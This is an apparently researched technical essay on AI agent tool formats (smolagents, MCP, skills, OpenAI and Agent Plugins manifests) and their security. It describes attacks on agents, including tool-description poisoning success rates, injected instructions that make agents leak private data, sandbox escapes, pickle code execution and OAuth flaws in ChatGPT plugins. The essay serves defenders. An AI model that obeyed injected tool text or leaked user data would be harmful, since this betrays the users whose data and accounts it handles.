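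Developers can also weaken the interpreter by adding modules to the approved list. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a 2026 report that, in version 1.24.0, a program could make the host machine send web requests on an attacker's behalf. Such requests can reach a company's internal services, which an outsider could not contact directly. Snyk, a security company, describes the attack as importing a module such as `requests` and lists no version that fixes it. `requests` is not among the modules in the tutorial's error message, so a developer would presumably have had to allow it first. *Autonomous AI Agents*, an analysis by the security consultancy NCC Group, advises against such additions. It recommends limiting generated code to logic, arithmetic, text and tool calls, and writing a specific, constrained tool for any contact with a database or the internet.

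These reports show that attacks were possible, but none describes an attacker harming a real user. An agent that reads only its developer's own files also gives outsiders fewer ways to attack than one that searches the web.

### The move to stronger sandboxes

Hugging Face now tells developers to run agent code in a sandbox. Version 1.26.0 supports Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers that developers can host themselves, and three cloud services: E2B, Modal and Blaxel. In the basic arrangement, the host calls the model from the developer's machine, sends the generated program to the sandbox and gets the output back. A program that deletes every file it can find would therefore delete the sandbox's files.

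A host that runs code remotely in E2B still has to read the results, which can expose it to attack, although an early version of the tutorial claimed that E2B made it "impossible for the code to affect your local environment". GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) describes a flaw in how smolagents' remote executor handled pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Loading a pickle file can run code, so an attacker could use a manipulated object to take over the machine that opened it. The current reference page lists JSON, which cannot run code when loaded, as the default format, and warns developers to turn pickle on only if they fully trust the place where the code runs. Snyk lists no fixed version for this flaw either, perhaps because the pickle option still exists.

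One sandbox is no longer on the list. When Roucher (2026) released *smolagents 1.25.0* on May 14, its README still offered a lightweight option built on WebAssembly, a format for running programs inside a browser or similar software. Tokarev and Pearl (2026), in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, report that they found ways to escape it and six other products with a similar design, and that Hugging Face removed it in May.

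The basic arrangement keeps passwords and keys out of the sandbox, so a harmful program cannot steal them there. Without them, however, code in the sandbox cannot call a model, which rules out agents that delegate work to other agents. For those agents, the April 2025 tutorial ran the whole system inside the sandbox and passed in the developer's Hugging Face access key. A harmful program could then read the key, even without reaching the developer's laptop.

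Developers also have to opt in to the sandbox. Tokarev and Pearl describe local execution as the default, and the first example in the README for version 1.26.0 creates an agent with web search and no sandbox setting. An agent copied from that example reads web pages written by strangers and runs the code it writes in the interpreter that, according to the README, is not a security boundary.

Sandboxes take effort to set up and can be slow to start, though Blaxel's virtual machines wake from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds, according to Hugging Face. Some developers have therefore returned to restricted interpreters. Hopper (2026), in *Pydantic Monty secure Python interpreter for AI agents*, describes one that the software company Pydantic wrote in the programming language Rust. It runs a small subset of Python within microseconds, and programs can call only the outside functions that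 the host supplies. This is close to Hugging Face's original idea, but Pydantic built its interpreter for isolation from the start.

Even a perfect interpreter or container would not ensure that the supplied tools are harmless, which the early argument also assumed. A tool that captions pictures is mostly harmless, but `delete_todo` is not. It has to reach the to-do company's server, where the lists are stored, so a three-line loop could empty all of a user's lists from inside the strictest sandbox. To prevent that, the developer has to build a limit into the tool, for instance by letting `delete_todo` remove only one item per request.

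## MCP servers and the plugin packages of 2026

Hugging Face's tools were Python functions that ran inside the developer's own program or in a sandbox beside it. Under the Model Context Protocol, the to-do company puts its functions in a separate program, an MCP server. The host asks the server which tools it offers, and the questions are the same whether the server runs on the user's laptop or elsewhere. (MCP's own documents use "client" for the part of the host that talks to the server.)

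### How a server declares its tools

The host begins by sending the server a request with the method `tools/list`. The messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for writing requests and replies in JSON in which each reply repeats the number of its request. A to-do server with a single tool could reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
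      {
        "name": "add_todo",
        "title": "Add a to-do item",
        "description": "Adds one item to one of the user's lists.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "list": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the list" },
            "item": { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the item" }
          },
          "required": ["list", "item"]
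        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The name, description and schema are the same as in a definition written directly for OpenAI's models, except that the schema is under `inputSchema`. The host converts the definition into the format its model uses and adds it to the context. The `title` is for people to read. A server can also supply icons, a schema for the tool's results, and annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" that a host must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

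The list of tools can depend on who requests it. If a user has given the host permission only to read, the server may include `get_lists` but not `add_todo`. The list can also change over time, and a server can notify hosts that have requested such notifications.

Under the MCP specification, tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may use the same one. If the to-do service and a recipe service both offer `search`, the host should distinguish them, for example by adding a different prefix to each server's tool names. The prefix should not rely on the name a server reports for itself, because another server can report the same name.

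When the model asks for milk to go on the groceries list, the host turns its tool call into a `tools/call` request. Sent to a remote server, and without the routine web headers, the request looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: add_todo
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_todo",
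    "arguments": { "list": "groceries", "item": "milk" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "example-host", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server adds the milk and returns a result, typically a short text such as "Added milk to groceries", which the host passes to the model. If the user has no list called "groceries", the server should return a result marked `isError` with an explanation. Hosts should show the model this error so that it can correct the arguments and try again. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol-level error instead, which a model is less likely to be able to fix.

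A server that needs more information can also return the result type `input_required` with a question, and the host then sends the original call again with the answer attached. A to-do server could use this to send the question "Delete all 40 items on groceries?" before emptying a list. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said it would use the mechanism to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. OpenAI's 2023 plugin files had no standard way to send such a question.

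### What changed in July 2026

Before the protocol version of July 28, 2026, a host and server began by exchanging `initialize` messages. A remote server could then assign a session identifier, which the host repeated in later requests. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, a company that ran its server on several machines therefore needed a shared store of session data and "sticky sessions", which send a user back to the same machine each time.

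The new version removes the opening exchange and the sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and the host's capabilities in its `_meta` field, and should also identify the host, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Any of the company's machines can therefore answer any request. A host can call `server/discover` first to learn a server's capabilities, but it does not have to.

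Some services still need to keep data between calls. In the specification's shopping cart example, one tool creates the cart and returns an identifier, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes the identifier when it calls the tool that adds an item. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. However, the model must also copy the identifier correctly.

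Hosts can now keep a copy of the tool list. In its reply, the to-do server uses `ttlMs` to suggest that the list will stay fresh for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, and `cacheScope` to prevent shared intermediaries from storing it for other users. If the provider corrects a tool's description, the model may still work from the old one for a few minutes. Servers should also return the tools in the same order each time, because model companies can often reuse their processing of unchanged text, which can make later requests cheaper.

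The tool's name also appears in the `Mcp-Name` header, so a company could block calls to `delete_todo` at its network gateway without reading the body of each request.

One change makes duplicate actions more likely. Hosts could previously resume a reply after a connection broke, but now they have to send the request again with a new number. If the to-do server had already added the milk when the connection failed, the second request might add it again. The provider can prevent this by checking for duplicates.

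The maintainers also marked three older features for removal, including one that lets a server request text from the host's model. All three will keep working for at least twelve months.

### Skills

An MCP server provides tools, but a user may also want the model to follow a particular procedure with them. A skill is a folder that contains such a procedure in a file called `SKILL.md`, along with any scripts, templates or reference documents it needs. The to-do company could supply this one:

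```md
---
name: weekly-groceries
description: Plans the week's dinners and adds missing ingredients to a list.
---

Ask the user how many dinners to plan. Call get_lists before adding
anything. Skip ingredients that are already on the list, even if the
capitalisation differs.
```

The host at first shows the model only a skill's name and description. The model reads the rest if a request seems to call for it. Until then, the skill takes up about 100 tokens, according to *Claude Skills & Agent Skills Explained* (Aleinikov, 2026). In 2023, a plugin provider had to fit its general instructions into `description_for_model`, which ChatGPT read whether or not it used the plugin.

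The skill above only affects how the model uses tools it already has, so it does not give the model access to any list. A skill with a script can do more, since a host that lets the model run commands may also run the script.

OpenAI recommends a skill alone if the model's existing tools are enough for the task, and an MCP server if the plugin has to connect to a service, log users in or run code on the provider's machines. A plugin often needs both, as the to-do company's does, and a plugin package lets the company distribute them as one item.

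### OpenAI's manifest of 2026

A plugin in OpenAI's format is a folder with a manifest at `.codex-plugin/plugin.json`. ChatGPT and Codex share the format. The to-do company's manifest could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "todo",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "description": "Manages to-do lists and plans groceries.",
  "skills": "./skills/",
  "mcpServers": "./.mcp.json",
  "interface": {
    "displayName": "TODO Manager",
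    "shortDescription": "Manages your TODOs",
    "capabilities": ["Read", "Write"],
    "privacyPolicyURL": "https://todo.example.com/privacy",
    "defaultPrompt": ["Use TODO Manager to plan this week's dinners."]
  }
}
```

OpenAI's *Package your plugin* sorts the fields by purpose. The first few identify the plugin, and a provider can add its own name, a licence, a link to the source code and search keywords. The `skills` and `mcpServers` fields give the locations of the skills and MCP servers in the folder. The `apps` field points to a file that refers to an MCP server the provider has already registered with ChatGPT.

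The fields under `interface` control what people see when they install the plugin. They include short and long descriptions, screenshots, suggested prompts, and links to the privacy policy and terms of service. The `capabilities` entry is part of this display. A plugin that listed only "Read" could still contain a server with a `delete_todo` tool, so someone would have to check the label against the server's actual tools.

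The manifest no longer has a separate description for the model, and it has no `auth` field. The skills and the server's tool definitions contain the text that steers the model, and the provider sets the login requirements in the MCP server.

A plugin for Codex can also contain lifecycle hooks, which are commands that the host runs when certain events occur, such as the start of a session. In OpenAI's example, the command starts a Python script from the plugin's folder. The model does not control whether a hook runs, so a user could not prevent it by rephrasing a request. Codex therefore does not run an installed plugin's hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted their current definition.

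### Marketplaces

In this setting a marketplace is a JSON file that lists plugins and where to find them. OpenAI's public plugin directory, where the company reviews submissions, is separate. A development team can keep a marketplace file alongside its code, and an individual can keep one in a home folder. An entry for the to-do plugin might read:

```json
{
  "name": "todo",
  "source": {
    "source": "url",
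    "url": "https://github.com/example/todo-plugin.git",
    "ref": "main"
  },
  "policy": {
    "installation": "AVAILABLE",
    "authentication": "ON_INSTALL"
  },
  "category": "Productivity"
}
```

The `policy` entry makes the plugin available without installing it automatically, and sets login to happen during installation rather than at first use. Whoever writes the marketplace file makes these choices, even if someone else provides the plugin. A team can use another value, `INSTALLED_BY_DEFAULT`, to give everyone the same plugin.

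The source can be a local folder, a Git repository, or a package from a JavaScript registry. In the example, `main` is the repository's main branch, whose contents change whenever the provider updates it. OpenAI also accepts a `sha`, which identifies one fixed version. Someone who installs a plugin by `sha` gets the files the marketplace's author chose, even if the provider or an intruder later changes the branch.

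Red Hat (2026) found that plugins for Anthropic's Claude Code were installed with no fixed version and no check of their contents. Anyone who reinstalled a plugin received whatever was on the default branch at that moment, so a single malicious change would have reached everyone who installed it afterwards. However, even if a package's version is fixed, the behaviour of a remote server it connects to can still change.

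GitHub lets business customers install or block particular plugins for Copilot, its programming assistant, and restrict installation to marketplaces they have approved.

### The Agent Plugins standard

By mid-2026 a provider that wanted to reach several hosts had to package the same skill and server several times. The software company Upstash had this problem with Context7, an MCP server that gives programming assistants up-to-date documentation. *Agent Plugins Explained* (Gules, 2026) describes how Upstash maintained four separate plugins, for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Copilot. The plugins had come to differ because the hosts supported different features.

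Agent Plugins 1.0 gives the shared parts one layout. Vercel, a web hosting company, proposed the format and developed it with the standard's other publishers. A version of the to-do plugin could have these files:

```text
todo/
├── plugin.json
├── mcp.json
├── skills/
│   └── weekly-groceries/
│       └── SKILL.md
└── com.github.copilot/
    └── hooks/
```

The manifest needs only two fields, the version of the standard and the plugin's name:

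```json
{
  "$schema": "https://agent-plugins.org/schemas/1.0.0/plugin.schema.json",
  "name": "todo"
}
```

The Agent Plugins specification permits eight more fields: `version`, `description`, `author`, `homepage`, `repository`, `license`, `keywords` and `extensions`. The first seven describe the plugin or its publisher, and `extensions` holds settings for particular hosts. If a provider adds any other field, such as `auth`, the host must report it, ignore it and load the rest of the plugin. If a required field is missing or a permitted one has the wrong type, the host normally has to reject the whole plugin.

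Hosts always look for skills in `skills/` and for servers in `mcp.json`, both at the top level of the folder, and the manifest cannot change these locations. A plugin may have either or both. If one server fails to start, the host still loads the skills and any other servers. In the to-do plugin, the model could then have the instructions for planning groceries without the `get_lists` tool it needs to follow them.

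A folder named after a host contains features that the standard does not cover. GitHub's products look for hooks, commands and custom agents in `com.github.copilot/`, and other hosts ignore that folder, so the same package can behave differently across hosts. For example, testing the to-do plugin in ChatGPT would not show what its hook does in GitHub's Copilot app.

A provider does not always need a package. In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, which explains why Google joined the project, Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) recommend using an `mcp.json` file without a package for one server that only has to work with one host. They also advise against making a plugin for a single skill.

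### Local commands and remote addresses

The to-do company could offer its service in two forms and declare both in `mcp.json`:

```json
{
  "$schema": "https://agent-plugins.org/schemas/1.0.0/mcp.schema.json",
  "mcpServers": {
    "todo-online": {
      "type": "streamable-http",
      "url": "https://todo.example.com/mcp"
    },
    "todo-local": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "./bin/todo-server",
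      "args": ["--file", "${PLUGIN_DATA}/lists.json"]
    }
  }
}
```

For `todo-online`, the host sends requests over the web to the given address. For `todo-local`, it starts the program `todo-server` on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (`stdio`), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Before starting the program, the host replaces `${PLUGIN_DATA}` with the path of a folder that it keeps for this plugin. The host must preserve that folder when the plugin is updated, so the user's lists survive, but it may delete the folder when the user removes the plugin.

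The standard restricts how a local server starts. The `command` has to name a single program, not a line of shell instructions, and if it is a path, it has to lead to a file inside the plugin's folder. These rules do not limit which files the program can open once it is running. The specification notes that they "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess". The documentation of Lens, a developer tool that can load plugins with an `mcp.json`, warns users that a local server runs with the same permissions as the Lens process that started it, and that installing a plugin amounts to running its code.

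A local server does not have to be in the package either. The `command` may be the name of a program already on the user's computer, and one of the specification's examples uses `npx`, which can download a JavaScript package and run it. A user could therefore inspect every file in such a plugin without seeing the code that would run.

Server addresses must use HTTPS unless the server is on the user's own machine. The provider can add fixed headers to the requests but must not put passwords or keys in them, because anyone with the package can read the headers.

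Agent Plugins' *Compatible Clients* lists nine hosts or families of hosts, including VS Code, Cursor and ChatGPT with Codex. All nine can load skills and both kinds of server, though a host that supports only skills still conforms to the standard.

### What moved out of the manifest

OpenAI's 2023 manifest named the authentication method and linked to a file that listed the endpoints. The Agent Plugins manifest identifies the plugin but does neither of these things. The server addresses are in `mcp.json`, and each server supplies its list of tools when the host connects. The format has no fields for OAuth settings or for references to a user's stored keys. Each host manages the login, decides what the plugin may do and chooses which publishers to trust.

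OpenAI's 2026 manifest is in between. It points to the servers and contains a privacy link and descriptions for the installation screen, but it too leaves the login method to the MCP server.

The change makes plugins harder to study from the outside. The links to API specifications that Iqbal and colleagues followed in 2023 are gone. A researcher comparing the tools of remote servers today would have to connect to each server and request its list of tools. Where the list depends on the user's permissions, the researcher would also need an account, and the provider could show a different list the next day.

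The manifest is no longer tied to the provider's own domain either. An Agent Plugin can come from any folder, and its manifest is valid even if the `author` field names a well-known company while `mcp.json` points to a stranger's server. Hosts are not allowed to reject a manifest merely because its `homepage` isn't a recognisable web address. To check who published a plugin, a marketplace or host needs evidence from outside the manifest.

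The old `auth` field was useful mainly because someone reading the manifest could see, before installing a plugin, that it used a shared service key or no login at all. With MCP, the host normally learns what a remote server requires when it tries to connect. A provider can therefore change its login system without publishing a new package, and the package cannot contradict the server.

### Reasons for a small standard

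The publishers wanted a format that many hosts could adopt quickly. The Agent Plugins home page describes it as "a small interoperability floor". Skills and MCP servers already had their own specifications and worked with several hosts, but hooks, commands and custom agents did not. Kirschner (2026), who represents Microsoft on the project, adds in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that hosts have not yet settled on consistent meanings or security models for these three. If one host asks before running a hook and another does not, a shared hook format could spread the weaker practice.

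The layout also has practical advantages. A plain folder is easier to inspect and keep under version control than an archive, which has to be unpacked first. Fixed locations mean that hosts don't have to work out which of several settings takes precedence. A short list of permitted fields lets a program catch misspelled field names.

Hou and colleagues defend leaving out installation, permissions and trust by arguing that a code editor, a command-line program and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. This is convincing for permission prompts, which a company might want to replace with a central policy, but less convincing for the publisher's identity. A signature proving who made the package would be equally useful to all three, and each could still decide how to use it. API Evangelist's *Agent Plugins* reports that the project lists signatures, the handling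 of secrets and a trust model among its open questions, and calls deciding whether to trust a plugin "the harder half" of the problem.

### The cost to providers

Upstash had to leave out parts of Context7 to fit the standard. Its Claude Code plugin had a command for looking up documentation and a subagent, a separate model run that did the searching so that the results didn't fill the main conversation. Its Cursor plugin had a rule that always applied. None of these is portable, so Upstash moved the instructions about when to look something up into a skill's description.

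Agent Plugins also reduced the login options. Some of Upstash's earlier plugins sent the user's API key in a header, which the host filled in from a setting on the user's machine. Under Agent Plugins, the host must send header text exactly as written, so Upstash's server would have received the name of the setting instead of the key. Upstash uses only OAuth in the new plugin and keeps the older versions for hosts that cannot open an OAuth login. For a local server, the provider likewise may not put a secret in the package or assume that the host will pass one on from the user's environment.

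The standard has not ended duplicate packaging either. In August 2026, Apache Magpie, an open-source project that distributes skills, shipped both an Agent Plugins manifest and manifests for individual hosts because no single format worked everywhere. Claude Code, for example, was not among the first hosts compatible with Agent Plugins. Its developer, Anthropic, wrote the Agent Skills specification but had no seat on the Agent Plugins committee at launch. Forkast interprets Anthropic's absence as a bet on features that the shared format leaves out, such as hooks and custom subagents, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

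The word "plugin" now covers more than MCP servers. Microsoft is moving agents, skills, connectors and MCP servers in its Copilot assistant behind a single "Plugins" button, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Agents are now part of Copilot Plugins* (2026). A user who installs a "plugin" may therefore be adding a page of instructions, a connection to a remote account or a program that runs on their own computer.

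## What these designs have in common and where they differ

Although a plugin can be any of these things, a single tool changes little from one system to the next. The to-do company could put the sentence "Adds one item to one of the user's lists" in an OpenAPI file, a Python function or an MCP server's tool list. In each case the model would read it before deciding whether to call `add_todo`. If the systems differed only in file format, a safety problem in one would affect the others, and a remedy for one would usually work for the rest.

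### The shared design

The claim rests on three premises:

- Each tool has a name, a description in prose, defined inputs, and a program or service that runs it.
- The model chooses a tool by reading the prose.
- The result returns to the same context in which the model wrote the call.

Current tools mostly have the parts on this list. Hugging Face's smolagents library can load an MCP server's tools for a code agent without the developer having to describe them again. That would be hard if the two systems' definitions of a tool were fundamentally different.

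The model also chooses tools in much the same way across systems. The MCP specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own, based on the conversation. A host may still present them differently, for example as buttons for the user to press. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined eleven agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API and found that none checked an MCP tool's description before passing it to the model.

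The model does not always read the results of its tool calls. Hugging Face's first agents ran a program after the model had finished writing it, so the tools' results went into the program's variables. In chat mode, according to Hugging Face, the host added the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier output to the next prompt. The model might therefore never read what a tool had returned. Today's code agents read their programs' output, but a program can leave some results out of it.

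Agent Plugins does not define tools. A package contains tools in this sense only if it includes an MCP server, so one that holds only skills has none. Other plugin formats vary even more. Hugging Face's *Plugin Anatomy*, a course page comparing four programming assistants, states that "There isn't one universal plugin shape". Claude Code and Codex plugins have a manifest, but a plugin for OpenCode is a JavaScript or TypeScript module. It can add tools and run its own code before every tool call, even if the model has chosen nothing from that plugin.

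### The four formats compared

| | OpenAI's 2023 plugins | Hugging Face's tools | MCP | Agent Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the description lives | The manifest and the OpenAPI file | The Python class or function | The server's reply to `tools/list` | For tools, as in MCP; for skills, `SKILL.md` |
| Who hosts the tool | The provider | Usually the developer, on their own machine or in a sandbox | The provider, or the user if the server is local | As in MCP; a skill's scripts run where the host runs commands |
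| Form of the call | A web request to an endpoint | A function call in a program, or a structured call | A `tools/call` request | As in MCP; a skill's text involves no call |
| Where the login requirement appears | The manifest's `auth` field | No standard field; the tool's code handles it | The server's response when the host connects | Outside the package, as in MCP |
| Who can change the tool after installation | The provider, though a new manifest needed resubmission | The developer, or the publisher of a tool that the program loads from the Hub again | The provider: at any time if remote, through an update if local | The publisher, by updating the package; a remote server's provider, at any time |
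| What the host can check before running it | The domain, the encryption and the form of the request | The program's imports and operations, and each tool's arguments | The tool's name, its arguments, and its annotations if the server is trustworthy | The package's layout, file paths and startup commands, then the same as in MCP |

Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that a malicious operator of a remote server could switch its descriptions on a timer. A local server normally changes only when the user installs an update, so the user can inspect the new version, although Schneider thinks few people do.

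Even a local server can change without a deliberate update if the host downloads it at each start. The command in one of Hugging Face's examples specifies version 0.1.3 of the package it fetches. Without the version number, a later start could fetch newer code.

The designs also differ in how much of a tool users and developers can inspect. A developer who loads a tool from the Hugging Face Hub has to set `trust_remote_code`, but can first read the tool's code in `tool.py`. Someone who connects to a remote server can't read the code, because it stays on the provider's machine.

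A host can check the form of results as well as calls. An MCP server may supply a schema for a tool's results, and the host should then check each result against it. Such a check would have caught the bare list that OpenAI's 2023 to-do server returned, but not the server's misleading "OK" after a failed deletion.

### Objections to the one-design claim

Each declaration describes one function, but a code agent can combine functions to do things that no declaration describes. One sample program in Hugging Face's 2023 prompt used a document-reading tool to find the oldest person in a document, then passed the answer to an image generator to make a banner. Someone who reviewed the two tools' descriptions separately would have had no reason to expect this use.

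Models that write structured calls can also combine tools, one step at a time. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations, users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session. But the host has fewer natural points at which to stop when the model writes code. A code agent can also sort, search or rewrite data between calls without using any declared tool, so Hugging Face's interpreter needs rules about imports and operations that a host for structured calls does not need.

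A different objection concerns local servers. The three premises cover only what happens when the model makes a call, but the host starts a local MCP server before then, and the server can act without any call. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker could put a harmful command in the settings that start the server, or harmful code in the server itself. Either would run with the host's privileges, even if the user never mentioned a to-do list. The definition of `add_todo` specifies two short text inputs and does not show this access.

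The same guidance requires a host that offers one-click setup of local servers to show the user the complete startup command and get approval, but it only recommends a sandbox. For the to-do company's local server, the user would see `./bin/todo-server` and a file path, and could learn very little from them about what the program does.

Skills fit the definition poorly for another reason. The model chooses the `weekly-groceries` skill by its description, as it would a tool, but the skill has no inputs, and no program has to run. Its text names `get_lists`, but a skill about writing polite emails might not name any function.

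The model should treat an ordinary tool's result as information, but it should follow a skill's text as long as this serves the user's request. This difference remains even if a defender of the claim treats a skill as a tool that returns a document. A filter that looked for instructions in tool results would then flag every skill. The boundary may become even less clear, since Kirschner reports that the MCP community is exploring how hosts could discover and load skills through MCP. The to-do company could then presumably revise its instructions as easily as it revises a remote tool's description.

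The claim is therefore accurate for most tool calls, but it doesn't cover code that runs without a call or text that the model follows without making one.

### A skill containing a script

Suppose the to-do company adds a script called `merge.sh` to `weekly-groceries`. The script combines duplicate items in a list the user has saved as a file, and `SKILL.md` contains an instruction to run it. Under the Agent Plugins specification, the host finds the skill by looking for `SKILL.md`, and the script is just another file in the skill's folder. The plugin manifest has no field for declaring the script's inputs or effects.

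The model can run the script only if the host gives it a tool for running commands. That command tool meets the definition of a tool because it has a name, a description and an input for the command, while the script is only part of the argument. If the host asks for approval, the user sees a command containing `merge.sh` and has to read the skill's text or the script to find out what it does.

The script can be inspected before it runs, unlike the code behind a remote tool. Agent Plugins also forbids hosts from running a package file whose path leads outside the plugin's folder, for instance through a link, but a script inside the folder could still delete files elsewhere.

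The company could avoid much of the difficulty by offering an MCP tool called `merge_duplicates`, with the name of a list as its only input. The host could then show the prompt "Merge duplicate items on groceries?", which most users would understand, though they would still have to trust the code behind the tool.

### A general code interpreter

A developer can declare a code interpreter in a few lines, with the name `run_python`, the description "Runs Python code" and one text input called `code`. The tool satisfies all three premises, but its definition is almost useless for judging a particular call. Any text fits the schema, so a program that deletes a folder passes the same check as one that adds two numbers. The tool reads or changes things depending on the program it is given, and no automatic check can determine the effect of every possible program.

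A model with a code interpreter tool makes an ordinary structured call whose argument is a program, while a code agent writes programs to call its other tools. This difference matters little for safety if the interpreter has free access to the computer and the network. According to the Model Context Protocol post, a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether the command-line tool came from an MCP server or was part of the host.

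The limits have to come from the environment. In a sandbox that contains a copy of one spreadsheet and has no network connection, a faulty program could ruin that copy. On the user's laptop, it could reach everything the host can open. The interpreter's declaration is the same in both cases, so a host has to judge the interpreter by its sandbox.

### A search tool that only reads

A web search tool fits the shared design easily because it takes a query and returns text. It changes nothing, so its provider could set MCP's `readOnlyHint` to true, and a host that trusted the provider might then run searches without asking the user. But `openWorldHint` would also be true because the tool contacts outside parties, so the host has reason to examine the results more carefully even though the tool is read-only.

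The Model Context Protocol post uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A web search brings in pages written by strangers and sends the query to another company. If the user has also connected `get_lists`, and one list holds questions for a doctor, the session meets all three conditions even though both tools only read data.

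The risk depends on who receives the query. If a search tool sends it to a reputable search company, an attacker would not normally see it. A tool that can fetch any web address is more dangerous, because it could send the doctor's questions directly to a server the attacker controls. A read-only label could be accurate for both tools.

### Which safety questions are shared

These designs share some problems because in each one a model acts on prose that other people have written. Suppose the to-do company offers its service as a 2023 plugin, a Python tool, a remote MCP server and a local MCP server. In all four versions, a false description could mislead the model. An honest but vague description could also mislead it, since Iqbal and colleagues warn that a model may interpret a plugin's functions too broadly or too narrowly. The model might also choose the wrong list or pass private text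 from one tool to another.

Only the local server and an unsandboxed Python tool could open the user's tax documents on their own. A remote server can change after installation, so a review done that day may be out of date the next morning. A local tool that keeps its lists in a file may not need a login.

The form of the call may also affect security. Shaikh and Montaruli found that attacks through tool text succeeded in 23% to 26% of tests in nine of their twelve configurations, but in 34% of tests with smolagents. They attribute the higher rate to the way smolagents presents tools as Python code. However, they compared whole frameworks, so other features of smolagents could have contributed.

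A safeguard against one kind of problem may not prevent the other. A sandbox could stop the local to-do server from accessing the tax documents, but the model would still rely on a false description of `add_todo`. Showing users the full description might help them notice suspicious text in any of the four versions, but it would not show them what the local server does when it starts.

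## Authentication and what it does not settle

When a request to delete an item reaches the to-do company's server, the company needs authentication to identify the caller and authorization, the granting of permissions, to determine what that caller may do. Neither can establish whether the user wanted this particular deletion.

The first question has two parts, because a host sends the request on a user's behalf. A server may need to identify the application, the person or both. The three kinds of login differ in how much they establish:

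| Login | Who is calling | What the caller may do | Whether the user wanted this call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | Whatever the server offers to everyone | Unknown |
| One key for the whole service | The host, but not the person | The same for every user | Unknown |
| A login for each user | The person's account, and sometimes the host | What the user approved when connecting | Unknown, though the user once agreed to the connection |

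A server that only looks up public holidays can reasonably go without a login. OpenAI's *Authentication*, a guide for plugin developers, accepts anonymous access for many read-only servers but recommends a user login for anything that exposes customers' data or makes changes.

Plugins for ChatGPT can no longer use shared service keys, as they could in 2023. A provider now marks each tool `noauth` or `oauth2`, and ChatGPT identifies itself with a certificate that OpenAI manages. OpenAI tells providers to use the certificate to recognise ChatGPT and OAuth to recognise the user.

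### An OAuth exchange for the to-do list

OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow one application to act on their account with another without sharing the password. An authorization server logs the user in and issues access tokens. The to-do company's MCP server then checks the tokens and runs the tools. The to-do company may operate both servers itself or have a specialist company handle logins.

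Suppose a user asks a chatbot what is on the groceries list, and the host has no token for the to-do service yet. The host opens the user's browser at an address like this one, shown without the special encoding that web addresses need:

```text
https://login.todo.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=example-chat
  &redirect_uri=https://chat.example.com/callback
  &scope=todos:read
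  &state=k3V9mQ
  &code_challenge=Yp7cR2
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The exchange then continues as follows:

1. The user logs in on the to-do company's own page. A consent screen shows that Example Chat wants to read the user's lists, and the user approves.
2. The authorization server sends the browser back to the `redirect_uri` with a short-lived code and the same `state` value.
3. The host sends the code to the authorization server and receives an access token in return.
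4. The host attaches the token to every request it makes to the MCP server, which checks it before running `get_lists`.

A token with the scope `todos:read` should work for `get_lists` but not for `delete_todo`. The provider decides what each scope includes, so a company could put both adding and deleting under a single `todos:write` scope.

The authorization code passes through the browser, where an attacker may be able to intercept it. A technique called PKCE makes a stolen code useless on its own. The host generates a secret and first sends only the `code_challenge`, a value that is computed from the secret and infeasible to reverse. The host sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code for a token, and the authorization server checks that the secret matches the `code_challenge`.

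The `state` value lets the host detect a code from an exchange that this user did not start. The host generates the value at random, remembers it, and checks that the same value comes back with the code. The authorization server also has to compare the `redirect_uri` with the addresses registered for the host. Otherwise, an attacker could change the address in the link and receive the code.

### The flaws in ChatGPT's plugin logins

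Salt Security (2024), which sells API protection, announced on March 13, 2024, that its research team, Salt Labs, had found three kinds of flaw in ChatGPT plugins. Each involved a missing check during login.

The first was in ChatGPT itself. When a user installed a plugin, the plugin's website issued a code, and ChatGPT completed the installation when the user submitted it. An attacker could get a user to submit a code for a malicious plugin, which ChatGPT would install with the attacker's credentials. The attacker might then receive anything the user typed. According to ZeroSecurity, ChatGPT did not verify that the user had started the installation, a check that a `state` value is meant to provide. Checking the credentials alone would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker's credentials could be valid.

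The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework for building plugins. PluginLab did not properly authenticate the person requesting a code, so an attacker could supply someone else's user ID and receive a code for that person's account. Salt Labs demonstrated this on AskTheCode, a plugin that answered questions about a user's source code on GitHub. An attacker could have accessed the GitHub repositories of anyone who used the plugin, and SecurityWeek reports that the victim would not have had to click anything.

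The third flaw affected several plugins that did not validate the address where the login code would be sent. An attacker could put a different address in a link and collect the code of any user who clicked the link. Security Affairs' *Researchers found multiple flaws in ChatGPT plugins* names Charts, a plugin by Kesem AI, as Salt Labs' example.

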